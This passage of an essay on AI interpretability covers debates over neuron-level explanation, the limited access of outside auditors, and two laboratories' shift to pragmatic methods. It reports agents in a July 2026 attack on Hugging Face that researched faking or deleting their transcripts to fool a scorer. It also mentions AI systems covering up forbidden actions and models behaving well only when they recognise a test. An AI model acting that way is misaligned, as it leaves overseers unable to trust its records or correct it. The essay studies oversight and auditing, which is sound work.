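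Nanda's other objection is that even correct labels for every neuron would not show what neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron that represents pointed objects but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and behaviour can depend on much larger groups. An auditor looking for deception needs to know what these combinations do.

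Cammarata expects a network's size to help, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He suggests that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for a vague concept such as deception among neurons that nobody understands. He also proposes that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels this claim highly speculative and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

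thezvi quotes two people at OpenAI who ranked the essay among the great moments in the history of the field, and another observer who noted that interpretability researchers seemed much less excited. thezvi thinks the work is good and important, but doesn't show that anyone will soon solve interpretability.

If Cammarata is right, the practical gain would still be large. Engineers could study neurons without training a replacement network, and they wouldn't have to worry about whether it was faithful or whether a second training run would give different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features in late layers match single neurons, which gives the idea some independent support.

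### What outside auditors can reach

An auditor without access to the model can't use the methods in earlier sections. These methods need different kinds of access, and companies usually give outsiders only one kind.

| Access | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Edit prompts, compare answers, read any reasoning text the company shows |
| Scores for every possible next token | Amplify the differences between two models |
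| Activations | Train probes, read features, use a lens |
| Weights and computing power | Patch, steer, fine-tune, train replacement networks |
| Training data and earlier snapshots | Trace a fault to its origin |

People investigating an AI incident may not have access to the model involved, as happened after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but could not send prompts to the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Henry also searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, which suggests that nobody on the investigation examined the model's internals.

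Relying on transcripts was especially risky in this case because the agents believed that a scorer would read them, and researched how to fake, edit or delete them. Saving activations as an independent record would have taken a lot of storage for 1,200 agents. If each agent processed a million tokens, the activations from a single layer, at 8,000 bytes per token, would fill 9.6 terabytes. Saving only a probe's score for each token would take a few gigabytes, but someone would have had to choose the probe beforehand.

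Monitoring the agents' chains of thought, a simpler safeguard, might have been enough. OpenAI was not running its current monitoring system at the time, but according to the company's own report, which Henry quotes, that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Open models remove most of the access problem, since anyone with enough computing power can study the weights of Qwen3 or Llama. However, their training data often stays private, and three of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing game needed training data. For closed models, the main proposal is to place auditors inside the companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants laws requiring independent testing and embedded evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees.

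Embedding evaluators in AI companies would also avoid a conflict with security. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters to protect the weights from theft, which makes it harder to send a model to an outside auditor. Evaluators who work on the premises can study a model without being sent a copy. But they also need permission to run experiments, a model that still runs, and enough time. Being on the premises was not enough for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who spent six days at OpenAI.

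### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues say they now try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where their skills give them an advantage. One reason for the change, given in the passage that Henry quotes, is that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of thought.

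Nanda's team wants frequent evidence that its work is useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes research built around proxy tasks, which are problems on current models with measurable results. If the eventual aim is to stop advanced models from behaving well only when they recognise a test, a proxy task could be to suppress test recognition in a current model and count how often it then misbehaves, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can see when a method fails at such a task, whereas they can work for years on describing a network without finding out whether the description helps anyone.

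The change followed the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple, boring technique that works. A team that judges methods by results will often end up using something like a probe, which reads a model's internals but explains little about them.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), says the team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical priorities are detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research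 on how models think and how they generalise from training.

Lindsey's reasons centre on how badly Anthropic needs interpretability tools, whereas the DeepMind team emphasised what its tools could not do. Reading a model's outputs and reasoning may become less effective as more of its thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People also want to know why Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

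This is a good argument for working on the problem, but not evidence that the tools can solve it. A model's ability to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't show that it hides its reasoning when it matters, although it does leave a monitor with less text to rely on. Lindsey wants to answer questions such as what led a model to a decision. These are close to the questions on which activation-reading tools gave no advantage in the CHIVE tests, though those tests excluded steering and patching, which an internal team can use.

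### How much to aim for

In April 2025, Amodei made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability, arguing that many of the dangers of AI come from opacity. Developers cannot predict or rule out deception in a system they don't understand, and they can find jailbreaks only by chance. In some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law requires an explanation of each decision, so opaque models can't be used. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could then try to fix a problem and scan the model again.

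He thought it very likely that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work. He called for more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two that they could use to work on interpretability. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models because the technique was too immature to write into law. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

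Much of this shows why interpretability would be valuable, but less of it shows that the goal is achievable. Amodei cites an exercise as evidence of practical use. It matches Anthropic's auditing game, in which the successful teams could search the training data as well as use interpretability tools.

Nanda once shared the ambition but now thinks its strongest form probably won't be achieved. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that interpretability can't be relied on alone to show that a powerful system is safe. An auditor may find signs of deception but can't rule it out without knowing that the unexplained parts of the system contain nothing important. Nanda doesn't expect researchers to solve this problem before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. He thinks methods that don't examine a system's internals are unreliable too,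 so he wants developers to combine many imperfect safeguards.

Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models will together miss only 4 per cent if their failures are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same models. This is a reason to keep a check of a model's internals even if it performs no better than reading transcripts, provided that it fails in different cases. That standard is much easier to meet than the one set by Amodei's scan.

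Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as weather and brains, whose behaviour people can't usefully explain by following each small part. A model can take up a terabyte, so there may be no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, by finding large-scale patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then monitoring or changing them.

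In practice, Hendrycks and Hiscott are closer to their opponents than their title suggests. Probes and steering vectors are patterns of the kind they favour, and both DeepMind and Anthropic use them. They object to the belief that researchers can explain a large network by listing its parts and connections. The evidence on coverage supports them, though it can't show that no such explanation exists. Their argument also doesn't rule out explaining a single behaviour, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted a bracket error from a circuit.

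In *On optimism for interpretability*, by contrast, Goodfire rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and believes that engineers can build frontier systems that people understand. The company has a financial interest in being right, since investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Amodei similarly hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

Cammarata's essay came out seven weeks before Anthropic announced its new priorities. If he is right that a network gets easier to understand as more of it is explained, the laboratories may be turning away from complete explanations just as such explanations become practical. The companion paper could provide evidence for or against this, especially if it shows whether labelled neurons let researchers predict a model's behaviour on inputs they have not tried.
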